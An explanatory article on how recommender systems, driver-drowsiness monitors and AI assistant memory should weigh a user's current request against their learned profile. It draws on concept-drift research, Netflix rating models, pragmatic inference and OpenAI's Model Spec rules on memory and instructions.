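# How personalised AI should respond when a user departs from their learned profile

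## What a learned profile is and what it means to depart from it

Personalised systems adapt what they show, suggest or do to each user. A streaming service ranks its films differently for each subscriber, some cars warn a driver whose steering has become erratic, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one conversation into the next. These systems all work from a learned profile, which is what the system has stored or inferred about a person from their past behaviour and statements. The profile serves as a prediction of what the person is likely to do or ask for next. A departure is behaviour or a request that was unlikely according to the profile.

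Users are bound to depart from their profiles, because what they want changes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, drew on a million records of real online activity and followed 1,554 trajectories of interest in particular categories. Preferences changed over time, and the same user could weight them differently from one moment to the next.

### How a profile comes about

A recommender system, the software that picks films, songs or products for a customer, usually builds its profile from clicks, purchases and ratings. Nobody has to fill in a form. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, sets out the arithmetic for film ratings. Start with the average rating across all films, say 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a critical viewer called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars fewer than the average viewer, so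 the first guess for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The model then adds a term for taste. It gives every film a row of numbers, q, and every viewer a matching row, p, and combines the two:

predicted rating = μ + b(viewer) + b(film) + q · p

Here μ is the overall average, the two b terms are the corrections for Joe and for *Titanic*, and q · p is large when the film and viewer suit each other. Some of the numbers in p and q may correspond to something recognisable, such as comedy versus drama, but others have no interpretation. Joe's profile is his b and his p. Spotify calls its version a Taste Profile and describes it as the company's interpretation of a listener's taste, based on what they play and how they play it.

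A learned profile can last for only a single car trip. Mercedes-Benz's *International Coffee Day*, a press statement about the company's drowsiness warning, describes how the car computes a new driver profile in the first few minutes of every trip and then compares it with current sensor readings. Such a record of one person's normal behaviour, kept for comparison with later behaviour, is called a personal baseline.

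An assistant's memory stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations and supplies them to later ones. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote an entry mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has built a memory from past chats since April 2025, and the 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources, and warns that the summary users can inspect may leave things out.

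Users explicitly ask for very little of what goes into their learned profile. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT records and found that only 4% came from an explicit request. The count relied on trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so it may have missed requests worded differently, but the share is so low that this would not change the finding much.

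### One person is a small sample

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when the data a model receives in use stop resembling the data it learned from. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the concept that the model learned. The inputs change when a cook who has asked about soup for years starts asking about bread. If the cook still asks "what's for dinner?" but the right answer is now different, the concept has changed.

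Even between large groups of users, differences in prompts can considerably worsen a model's performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small language models on real prompts from one period, region or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. These models lost an average of 73% of comparisons with models trained on matching data. Seegmiller and Preum could not study individual users because most people had sent too few prompts to train a model on or to analyse, so they grouped users by how early they had appeared and how much they wrote.

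One person differs from a population mainly in how little data they provide. Koren observes that each customer drifts in a different direction and on a different schedule, and that modelling customers one at a time leaves far less data for detecting any change. The Netflix data in that study held more than 100 million ratings from about half a million customers, or some 200 ratings each over as much as six years. Averaging over many customers also cancels out chance purchases. If ice cream sales jump in May, a shop can see that thousands of customers moved together, but it has nobody to average over when it looks at one customer who bought ice cream that month.

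Often there is also no record of the user's actual intent or condition. A user's true intent on a given visit usually stays unknown unless the system asks, so the software must infer it from the user's actions (Jannach and Zanker, *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems*, 2024). If someone gets lentil recipes and closes the app, the app has no record of why. Similarly, no instrument measures fatigue directly, so a car can only infer it from its after-effects, which differ between drivers (Langer, Abendroth and Bruder, *Driver Condition Detection*, a handbook chapter).

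### Six explanations for a beef stew

Suppose an assistant has recorded three years of vegetarian recipes for one user, and this evening it receives a request for a beef stew. The request is the present signal, meaning what the person is saying or doing now, as opposed to their history. At least six explanations fit it.

| Explanation | In the stew case | The request | The profile |
|---|---|---|---|
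| Passing exception | The user fancies beef once, and the old habit resumes | Give the recipe | Leave it alone |
| Different context | The user cooks meat whenever a parent visits | Give the recipe | Add a habit that holds only for those visits |
| Lasting change | The user eats meat again, and the old habit no longer describes them | Give the recipe | Mark the vegetarian preference as out of date |
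| Altered state | The user is exhausted or distressed and wants something they would normally refuse | Check on the person first | Learn nothing about taste from the episode |
| Another person | A flatmate is typing | Give the recipe | Keep the request out of it |
| Wrong from the start | The user always ate meat, and the recipes were for a vegetarian partner | Give the recipe | Correct the original entry |

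In five of the six rows, the user gets the recipe right away. The explanations differ in how the assistant should update the profile, and a mistake there affects later suggestions too. An assistant that mistakes a single craving for a lasting change will suggest brisket for weeks. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep suggesting lentils to someone who has had enough of them.

Research on concept drift, the machine-learning term for change over time in the process that generates data, classifies these changes by shape. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, illustrates the shapes with a news reader called Kate. Kate develops a sudden interest in New Zealand meat prices because of a writing assignment, a slowly growing interest in property as she warms to the idea of buying a flat, and a recurring interest in Formula 1 drivers' biographies in weeks when there has been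 a race. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses the same shapes (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent). The shapes describe how the data changes but not why. Kate's interest in meat prices counts as sudden drift, but she may well lose it once the article is done, which would make it a passing exception. Her interest in property is preference drift, a gradual change in what a person wants. Žliobaitė notes that the first few instances of a gradual change are easy to confuse with random noise, and one beef stew could be such noise.

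Lasting changes tend to be partial. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trace shifts in preference to causes that a recommender cannot observe. Their example is pregnancy, which alters some of a customer's tastes and leaves others, such as a liking for seafood, unchanged. Similarly, a user who has gone back to meat probably still dislikes coriander, so wiping the whole profile would be as much a mistake as ignoring the change. Some changes appear as implicit conflicts, in which a user states a new fact that makes a stored one false or inapplicable without mentioning the stored one. For example, when a user mentions a doctor's advice to eat red meat, the stored preference for vegetarian food no longer applies, even though the user said nothing about vegetarianism.

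Context and other people often affect what is played on a music streaming account. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) gives three reasons why listening can misrepresent taste. People play music for a purpose such as sleep or exercise, they play it for others, such as children or party guests, and they share accounts. Spotify added a button that lets listeners remove a playlist from their own profile. This leaves the decision to the listener, who alone knows why the music was played. Koren describes how a shared account merges the members of a household into a single "meta-user", although they have different tastes and should be modelled separately.

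A profile can be wrong from the start. Dash and colleagues describe a user who typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", which led ChatGPT to store "User likes Nirvana." Inferring "user is vegetarian" from three years of vegetarian recipes is the same leap. When the researchers had a language model grade every memory against the user's full history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low grades were unfair, because the model had no access to files that users had uploaded. Participants who had any memories averaged about 32 each, which would put up to three doubtful entries in a typical profile. Even a true entry can lead to over-personalisation, the use of stored information about a person where it does not help or does harm. An example would be giving vegetarian tips in reply to a question about the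 economics of cattle farming.

What an assistant can do about this depends on what its memory can record. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) argues that most memory systems record what a user said or did but not how far to trust it, so a one-off instruction looks the same as a standing preference. Its own system stores each entry with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations in which it applies) and its status (active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request). The stew could then be recorded as a single request, for tonight only, alongside a vegetarian preference with three years of evidence behind it. These fields let the system record an explanation for the departure, but choosing the right explanation is a separate and harder problem.

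### False alarms and misses

Any rule for spotting change will sometimes report a change that has not happened (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to report one that has (a miss). A drowsiness detector in a car, for example, may tell an alert driver to take a break or fail to warn a drowsy one. Designers can make one error rarer by moving the threshold at which the system reacts, but this makes the other more common, and they cannot eliminate both with a given set of sensors.

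The threshold for reacting depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the change is real, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from reacting and p × M from staying silent, so reacting is better whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). With a film recommendation, a false alarm produces a row of unwanted war films and a miss leaves some stale suggestions. The viewer can scroll past either, so the two harms are small and roughly equal, and the threshold is near 50%. With a sleepy driver, a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm. Langer and colleagues cite a study of drivers on ordinary roads in which fatigue raised the risk of a crash or near-crash four to six times. A false alarm produces only a chime and a coffee-cup symbol on the dashboard. If a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a warning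 would be worthwhile whenever the probability exceeded 1%.

The sum leaves out the effect of false alarms on drivers' trust. Of the warnings that a car gives at 1% probability, 99 in every 100 are false. Langer and colleagues write that drivers can generally judge their own condition, so they notice the errors, lose trust in the system and may ignore its later warnings. F is therefore larger than a moment's annoyance, because each false alarm makes the next true one less useful. It is hard for outsiders to judge how manufacturers balance false alarms against missed ones, because figures on both are rare.

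The stew example is similar to the film recommendation, but a small change would make it very different. If the stored entry were a peanut allergy and the user asked for satay, an assistant that wrongly concluded the allergy was over could put somebody in hospital, whereas one that wrongly assumed it persisted would only make the user type a line to correct it. Here the false alarm is the more harmful error, the opposite of the car example.

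### Four responses

People who build and study these systems defend four ways of responding to a departure. Some would have the system follow the present signal, because the user knows more about what they want for dinner tonight than any record can show. Others would have it keep giving weight to the history, because one request is weak evidence against three years of them. A third approach, which comes from driver monitoring, treats the departure itself as a possible warning about the user's state. A fourth is for the system to ask the user, or to show the assumption it is working from so that the user can correct it.

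## The view that the current request should govern

When a user with three years of vegetarian recipes asks for a beef stew recipe, the simplest response is to provide one. People who defend this as a general rule can still find the learned profile useful, but they hold that the current request should override it wherever the two conflict.

Users know far more about their situation than their history contains. A recipe assistant has a list of what a user has cooked before, but the user also knows who is coming to dinner, what is in the fridge and what their doctor recently advised. A longer list would not help, because it would still lack these facts.

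Following the request also means the assistant doesn't have to work out why the user made it. Unless the user is exhausted or distressed, every likely reason for the stew request calls for the same immediate answer, and the assistant can wait for more evidence before deciding what to store.

A request is also more direct evidence of intent than a record of past behaviour. The recipes show what the user tends to cook, while the request concerns this meal. If a café regular who has had tea every morning for a year orders coffee, a waiter who brings tea has mistakenly followed the customer's habit instead of the order.

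Accuracy is not the only reason to follow the current request. People should also be free to act out of character without first having to persuade an assistant. When someone leaves a religion or changes their politics, a system trained on their past will classify the change as a mistake. Requiring reasons for every departure would mainly burden people who are changing, and they may not want to explain themselves to anybody. Users also ask assistants to save very little of what their profiles contain, so an assistant that favoured the profile would usually be putting an entry nobody asked it to keep ahead of what the user has just said.

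OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related argument that a model should follow instructions from those entitled to give them, even when others would object to the outcome, out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The passage is about models that would choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. If models should not have that power over moral questions, it is hard to see why they should have it over everyday choices such as what a user eats for dinner.

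### OpenAI's rules on instructions and memory

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, last revised on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. But it also asks models to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand the intentions behind them.

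*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, describes the five levels of authority that OpenAI's Model Spec assigns to its principles. Nothing in a conversation can override a principle at the top level, Root. OpenAI sets System-level principles according to the product and the user's age, and developers can change Developer-level principles. Users can override a User-level principle with an explicit instruction. A clear implication from context is enough to override a principle at the lowest level, Guideline. OpenAI wants to keep as many principles as it can at the Guideline level, to give users latitude and avoid paternalism.

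The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added a section on memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, reports the rule most relevant to departures: preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. In the stew example, "User is vegetarian" is inferred from old recipes, while "beef" is explicit in the request, so the user gets beef. The section also asks models not to treat a request made in one particular context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, so a single request for beef stew would not lead the model to record the user as a meat-eater.

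What a user stated in earlier conversations deserves more weight than what the model inferred. Models should carry over stated preferences and corrections so that users need not repeat themselves, and should keep what a user said separate from what the model concluded, as 日本時事新聞 reports. If the user had once written "never suggest meat", the stew request would conflict with an earlier explicit instruction. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the Spec, explicit instructions override implicit ones at the same level, and after that later instructions override earlier ones. The user would therefore still get the stew, but only because the request is newer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

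Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", the passage that comes closest to stating the whole view. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, for example, but it should not act on a guess about the user's eventual choice as if the user had already made it. A learned profile is a similar prediction about what the user will choose.

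OpenAI limits what a model should infer from a user's profile, even when no instruction conflicts with that profile. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but a model should not assume they want one based on its guess about what they would like to hear. Someone whose history leans heavily to one side in politics should still get an objective answer to a neutral question.

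These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect them. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgement in a case like the stew.

### Why would this user put it that way?

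The rules so far rest on autonomy and on the order in which instructions arrive. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of support, drawn from the study of how people understand one another. It starts from the observation that speakers use as few words as they can and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. The paper uses the Rational Speech Acts model of conversation, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by considering why the speaker chose those words over others.

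Their example is a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant's memory search finds this preference because it also concerns audio, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. A sensible person would realise that someone asking for help with sleeping doesn't want fast tracks.

The formula has two parts:

P(intent | profile, request) ∝ P(request | intent, profile) × P(intent | profile)

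The last term is how likely each intent was, given the profile, before the user typed anything. The middle term is how likely a person with this profile and intent would be to use these words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms for each possible intent, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Invented numbers can illustrate the stew example. A user who has asked for vegetarian recipes for three years types "a recipe for beef stew", and could want either real beef or a meatless imitation. Based on the profile alone, there is a 2% chance that they want real beef and a 98% chance that they want the imitation. Someone who wanted real beef would use these words, say, 90% of the time. Someone who wanted the imitation would nearly always add "vegetarian" or "meat-free", and would write only "beef stew" 0.2% of the time.

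real beef: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

imitation: 0.002 × 0.98 = 0.00196

Real beef accounts for 0.018 of the total 0.01996, or 90%. The wording favours real beef by 450 to 1, which easily outweighs the profile's 49 to 1 preference for the imitation.

Now suppose the user asks for "a recipe for a hearty stew". People who want real beef and people who want imitation beef are about equally likely to use that phrase, so the probability of real beef stays at the profile's 2%. The same formula that led to a beef recipe in the previous example now leads to a vegetarian stew.

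Feng and colleagues compare this listener with two cruder assistants. The first ignores the profile and combines how well the words fit each answer with what people in general want. In this example, 80% of people who ask for a stew want beef, and "beef stew" fits real beef three times as well as the imitation. The second assistant adds the profile to the prompt and looks for an answer that fits both the request and the profile. The imitation fits both reasonably well, so in this example it scores twice as high as real beef for the first request and five times as high for the second. The assistant then multiplies these scores by the profile's 98% and 2%. With these numbers, which are also invented, the three assistants would give real beef the following probabilities.

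| Assistant | "a recipe for beef stew" | "a recipe for a hearty stew" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the profile | 92% | 80% |
| Adds the profile to the prompt | 1% | Under 1% |
| Considers why this user chose these words | 90% | 2% |

The first assistant gives beef to a vegetarian who wanted something warm. The second gives a meat substitute to someone who asked for beef, because it counts the profile twice, once in judging the fit and again in judging what the user probably wants. The third also uses the profile twice, but the first time only to predict how this user would word a request. A real language model with a memory in its prompt does not do this calculation, so the 1% exaggerates the fault. However, Feng and colleagues found that models tend to overuse stored preferences.

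The formula is hard to implement because nobody has data on how often a given user would choose a given phrase. Feng and colleagues' tool, RP-Reasoner, uses a language model to write the request that the user would ideally have typed for each possible intent, then compares each of these with the real request. If the user could easily have found much better words for an intent, they probably did not have that intent. The tool ranks the intents by this comparison and separately by how well they suit the profile, then adds the two ranks.

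Adding ranks ignores how far apart the options are. In the stew example, real beef ranks first on wording and second on profile, and the imitation ranks the other way round, so the two tie. RP-Reasoner breaks ties at random, and would do so here even though the odds are 450 to 1 on one side and 49 to 1 on the other. In tests with several stored preferences at once, it still handled all of them correctly in 24% of cases, against 7% for the best simpler method in the same comparison. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the figures were 73% and 48%. The tests cover whether a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it, so they are better evidence about irrelevant memories than about requests that flatly contradict the profile.

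### Filling a gap and overruling

The main objection to letting the request govern is that most requests leave out information the assistant needs. "A recipe for stew" doesn't specify how many people will eat it, whether the kitchen has a slow cooker, whether to use grams or cups, or whether anyone has an allergy. An assistant that worked from the request alone would be the first assistant in the table, and its users would have to repeat these details every time they asked for a recipe.

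Defenders of the view can reply that a system may use a user's history to fill gaps in a request, but not to overrule it. The system fills a gap when it uses a stored preference to choose among answers the request leaves open. It overrules the request when it removes or replaces something the user specified. If a user asks for a beef stew recipe, for example, the system may give the quantities in grams, or cut the salt if the user has asked for less salt before, but it may not replace the beef with mushrooms.

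The formula reproduces part of this distinction. The wording of "hearty stew" was neutral, so the profile determined the result, whereas the wording of "beef stew" outweighed the profile. But because the formula only weighs the two against each other, a strong enough profile can outweigh even a clear request. If the profile had put the probability of real beef at 1 in 100,000 instead of 2 in 100, the same calculation would favour the imitation by more than 200 to 1. So OpenAI's "never" does not follow from the formula and needs a separate justification.

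Part of that defence is that profiles are rarely good enough to justify such extreme odds. Dash and colleagues graded 4% of ChatGPT's memories as unsupported, and a system whose entries are wrong even half that often cannot justify odds of 100,000 to 1. Mistakes that come from following the profile are also harder for users to correct. A user who asked for beef and got mushrooms has to work out that an old memory was responsible, while a user who got what they typed but wanted something else can see what happened and reword the request. KIberblick reports that the October Spec addresses this problem with the principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation.

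Using stored context to fill gaps can also do damage, even when it overrules nothing. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool that gathered research papers to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and the tool left these out for months. No later instruction contradicted the rule, so giving priority to later instructions would have made no difference, and nothing looked like an error because the only symptom was missing papers. Illingworth read the memory file only after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. Under the new section of the Spec, models should weigh the usefulness of stored context against risks such as its being out of date. This is the right principle, but a model can apply it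 only if it can detect how old a rule is.

### When it is unclear what the user said

The ban on overruling the user assumes that what the user said is clear. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The same complaint applies to the stew example, because the request includes the word "beef".

Suppose the same user has asked for "a burger recipe" dozens of times before, and has been happy with a bean burger every time. For this person, "burger" alone is ordinary shorthand for a bean burger. If someone who wanted a bean burger would use that shorthand 10% of the time instead of 0.2%, and the other invented numbers stayed the same, the probability that the user wants real meat would fall from 90% to 16%. A bean burger is then the right answer, and giving it doesn't overrule the request, because the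 profile helped to establish what the user meant.

An assistant could overrule a vegetarian's request for beef and present this as interpretation, by claiming that "beef" must mean a substitute. One way to prevent this is to interpret a word only by how the user has used it before. If the user has often written "burger" to mean a bean burger but has never used "beef" to mean anything other than beef, the assistant would take "beef" literally, even if the user is fond of lentils.

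Allergies are a harder case. If a user's profile contains a peanut allergy and they ask for "a curry", the assistant should leave out peanuts, which is a clear case of filling a gap. If they ask for "chicken satay", they have not mentioned peanuts but have named a dish that usually comes with a peanut sauce. They may be relying on the assistant to adapt the sauce, they may be cooking for somebody else, or they may not have thought about it. The formula at least applies in the first two cases, but it fails in the third because it assumes the user chose their words with the profile in mind.

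People are more likely to forget other people's allergies than their own. A parent might tell the assistant in spring that their daughter's friend is allergic to nuts, then ask in autumn for a walnut brownie recipe for the birthday party. An assistant that always put explicit and recent words first would follow the new request over the older note and supply the recipe without comment, and the friend could have a serious allergic reaction.

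The case for following requests assumed that the user knows things the record leaves out, but here the record contains something the parent has momentarily forgotten. Unlike "user is vegetarian", the allergy entry describes what would make a child ill, and a request for brownies is no evidence that this has changed. Silently replacing the walnuts would still be presumptuous, because the friend may not be coming. The assistant can give the recipe with a reminder of the allergy above it. The satay request leaves open whether to use peanuts, so the assistant can offer a sauce without them and mention that it has done so.

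OpenAI's rules are similar. KIberblick reports that under them, a model should disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would be expensive. The Spec gives the example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

日本時事新聞 describes a second example from the Spec, in which a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation to order the cake immediately, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, because that gives the request too much weight. The approved response is to ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. If the later instruction always won, the assistant would order the cake, but the user wrote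 the earlier instruction for requests like this one. To get the cake, the user need only confirm that the exception is deliberate, without giving a reason.

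## The view that history should keep its weight, and the evidence from recommender systems

A recommender system usually has no request to follow, so the case for relying on history is much stronger than in the beef stew example. A click can come from real interest, boredom or an accidental tap, and many apparent departures are over by the next day. A system that rebuilt its profile around each one would keep losing what it had learned over the years.

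In a narrower form of the view, a request should barely change an assistant's profile of the user, even when the request decides tonight's recipe. How far one observation should move a profile is a statistical question, and it has an exact answer for one simple kind of preference.

### How much one observation should count

Suppose a recipe assistant keeps an estimate of how hot a user likes their food, on a scale from 0 to 10. The user's real liking wanders slightly from one dinner to the next. Each dinner they choose reflects that liking plus some noise, such as a cold, a guest or a craving:

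liking at the next dinner = liking now + change

dinner chosen = liking now + noise

The change and the noise both average zero. Let q be the variance of the change (its average squared size) divided by the variance of the noise. When q is small, most apparent departures are noise.

If we measure variances in units of the noise variance, the noise has a variance of 1 and the change has a variance of q. Let p be the variance of the error in the assistant's estimate just before a new dinner. We can then find K, the best weight for that dinner, in four steps.

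1. The assistant has two estimates of the same liking: its old one, with error variance p, and the new dinner, with error variance 1. The best average weights each by its precision, which gives the new dinner a weight of K = p / (p + 1).
2. Averaging the two reduces the error variance to p / (p + 1), which is K again.
3. The user's liking changes before the next dinner, which adds q. In the long run the error variance is the same before every dinner, so p = K + q.
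4. Substituting this into the first step gives K² + qK − q = 0, which has one positive solution:

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

After each dinner, the assistant multiplies its old estimate by 1 − K, multiplies the new observation by K, and adds the two, so every earlier dinner loses the same fraction of its weight each time. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, measures how long an observation matters by counting the steps until it has a tenth of the weight of the newest one. The table gives this number of steps for four values of q. The last column is for an assistant that uses only the latest observation as its estimate. It gives that assistant's squared error in predicting the user's liking at the next dinner, as a multiple of the lowest achievable squared error.

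| q | Weight of the newest dinner | Dinners until the weight falls to a tenth | Error from copying the latest dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 23 | 9.6 times the minimum |
| 0.04 | 18% | 12 | 4.7 times |
| 0.1 | 27% | 7 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 62% | 2 | 1.2 times |

If the estimate is 3 and the user orders a curry rated 8, the estimate rises to 3.5 at q = 0.01 and to 6.1 at q = 1. If the user goes back to 3 the next evening, the assistant using q = 1 will have suggested food twice as hot as they wanted. It will also have discounted most of the user's earlier history, because the last three dinners carry 94% of the total weight at q = 1, compared with 26% at q = 0.01.

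Economists used this kind of average before anybody built a recommender. QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that people forecast their income from a weighted average of past income, with weights that fade at a constant rate. Friedman's argument was informal, but in 1960 John Muth worked backwards to find conditions under which the rule gives the best forecast. Those conditions are the two equations above, so the rule also gives the best forecast of a user's preference if that preference changes as the equations describe.

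When real changes in a preference are as large as the noise, the formula gives most of the weight to the latest observation, and relying on that observation alone loses little accuracy. So anyone who argues that history should keep its weight has to show that q is small for the preference in question. It could easily be small for a liking for spicy food and large for an interest in this week's news.

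### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is sudden change. A user who develops a stomach ulcer may go from 8 to 1 overnight. The formula assumes that changes are small and frequent, so at q = 0.01 the estimate closes only a tenth of the remaining gap with each dinner. It would take 23 dinners to close nine-tenths of it, and until then the assistant would keep suggesting food that hurts. A system that detected the jump could start afresh, but detecting one from a few observations is hard.

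Shephard's own model lets q, the ratio of real change to noise, vary over time, so old data lose weight faster in some periods than in others. The method runs a thousand or more copies of the basic calculation in parallel and keeps those that best predict the incoming data. Shephard applied it to quarterly US inflation. An assistant that worked similarly would give new dinners more weight after a run of surprises, although it would have much less data to learn from if the user cooked only now and then.

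The formula also treats the noise at each dinner as independent of the noise at the previous one. If a parent who loves chillies comes to stay for a week, the assistant counts the seven hot dinners as seven separate pieces of evidence, although they have the same cause. Even at q = 0.01, seven dinners in a row would move the estimate halfway to the parent's taste. The formula also can't represent a habit that returns, such as hot food every time the parent visits. Choosing the best weight for a single observation doesn't solve either problem, and the designers of recommender systems have mostly dealt with them by keeping more than one profile.

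### Separate profiles for recent and lasting interests

An early example was News Dude, an animated character that read news stories aloud. *A Hybrid User Model for News Story Classification* (Billsus and Pazzani, 1999) described it as a step towards a car radio that would choose stories for each driver. Listeners could interrupt a story to mark it as interesting, uninteresting or already known, or to ask for more.

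News Dude kept two models of each listener. The short-term model held the 100 most recently rated stories and compared each new story's wording with theirs. If any were similar enough, it used their ratings to predict the new story's score. One rated report on a Space Shuttle mission was enough for it to find the follow-up stories. If a new story was almost identical to an earlier one, the model lowered the new story's score, because the listener had presumably already heard the news.

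Stories that resembled nothing recent went to the long-term model. That model used all the listener's ratings to learn which of about 200 hand-picked words, including country names and business and sport terms, tended to appear in stories the listener liked. It classified a story only if at least three of the story's words supported the same classification. Otherwise the story received a fairly low default score.

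Ten people trained News Dude for between four and eight days and rated about 3,000 stories. The short-term and long-term models together classified stories more accurately than either did alone. When the short-term model predicted that a story would interest the listener, it was usually right, but it missed many interesting stories. The long-term model found more of them but also made more false predictions. The test was very small, and Billsus and Pazzani did not expect the overall scores to generalise. Still, the design shows that history can be useful without being weighed against recent behaviour, because News Dude consulted it only when recent behaviour gave no basis for a prediction.

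Koren ran a far larger test on the Netflix ratings. He first tried to favour recent tastes by reducing the influence of old ratings during training. Accuracy improved as the reduction became milder, and was best with no reduction. Viewers' tastes did change over the years, but much of the old preference persisted, and each viewer had supplied so few ratings that discounting the old ones lost useful information.

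This result only partly supports defenders of history. Old ratings also help a recommender learn how films relate to one another. If a viewer rated two thrillers highly in the same week of 2001, that is evidence that the thrillers are alike, even after the viewer has moved on to crime dramas. A second model in the same paper kept every old rating for this purpose, but let the influence of one rating on the prediction of another fade with the time between them, at a different rate for each viewer. This reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885 stars. So the system should keep the old data, but it need not assume that the person still has the old taste.

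Koren's main model splits each viewer's rating habits into a stable part, a slow drift, and a separate correction for each day the viewer rated anything. The daily correction was needed because a viewer's ratings from a single day tend to cluster around one value. The simple formula ignores the shared causes of this clustering: the viewer may be in a good mood or comparing the films with one another, or someone else in the household may be rating.

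To compare the parts, Koren first left out individual taste in films and predicted ratings only from how generously each viewer rated and how well liked each film was. The figures are typical errors in stars, with large mistakes given more weight.

| What the model allows to change | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| The popularity of films | 0.9771 |
| Also a slow drift in each viewer's generosity | 0.9731 |
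| Also a correction for each viewer and day | 0.9605 |

Even small reductions in error were hard to achieve. Netflix offered a prize for reducing its own recommender's error of 0.9514 by 10%, and the winners needed almost three years. The daily correction reduced the error about three times as much as accounting for slow drift did, so short-lived departures mattered more than gradual changes in these data.

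Correcting for past days improves predictions for future days, even though the model sets the unknown correction for a future day to zero. Koren explains that the benefit comes from cleaning the record. If a viewer gave unusually high marks on one day, the daily correction absorbs them, and the stable part of the profile stays where it was. The model is designed to treat that day as a passing exception without discarding its ratings.

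### Models that ignore history, and mixtures that learn the weighting

A strong challenge to relying on history came from session-based models, which use only the current visit. One of the best known, GRU4Rec, is a neural network that predicts a person's next click from the sequence of items they have clicked on in this session. Two people who have clicked on the same items in the same order get the same recommendations, even if their earlier visits were different.

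Do, Le and Lauw (2025), in *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences*, compared GRU4Rec with BPR, a standard model that learns a lasting profile for each user and ignores the order of events. For every test click, they recorded which model had ranked the clicked item higher. On average, BPR ranked it higher 39% of the time in the Diginetica dataset and 38% in RetailRocket, but the share for individual users ranged from 0% to 100%.

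A fixed weight for the latest behaviour would therefore suit many users badly. CoVE, a framework built by Do and colleagues, learns the weights instead. It combines four existing models, which they call experts. The short-term experts are GRU4Rec and a version of SASRec, which processes the session with the attention mechanism used in language models. The long-term experts are BPR and FPMC, which combines a user's lasting tastes with the tendency of one item to follow another.

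A small extra network, the gate, assigns a weight to each expert. In one version of CoVE, every expert gives every item a score, s, and the gate's weights, g, determine the total:

score(item) = g₁ · s₁(item) + g₂ · s₂(item) + g₃ · s₃(item) + g₄ · s₄(item)

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and vary with the user and the session. Training adjusts the gate and all four experts together so that items people went on to click score higher than items they did not click. When CoVE makes recommendations, it uses only the experts with the largest weights. The other version of CoVE blends the experts' internal descriptions of the user and the items before it calculates a score.

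One item in the Diginetica data illustrates the difference between this and a fixed K. CoVE correctly recommended it to three people. For one of them, the gate gave 72% of the weight to FPMC, a long-term expert. For the other two, it gave the most weight, 54% and 59%, to SASRec, which used only their current session.

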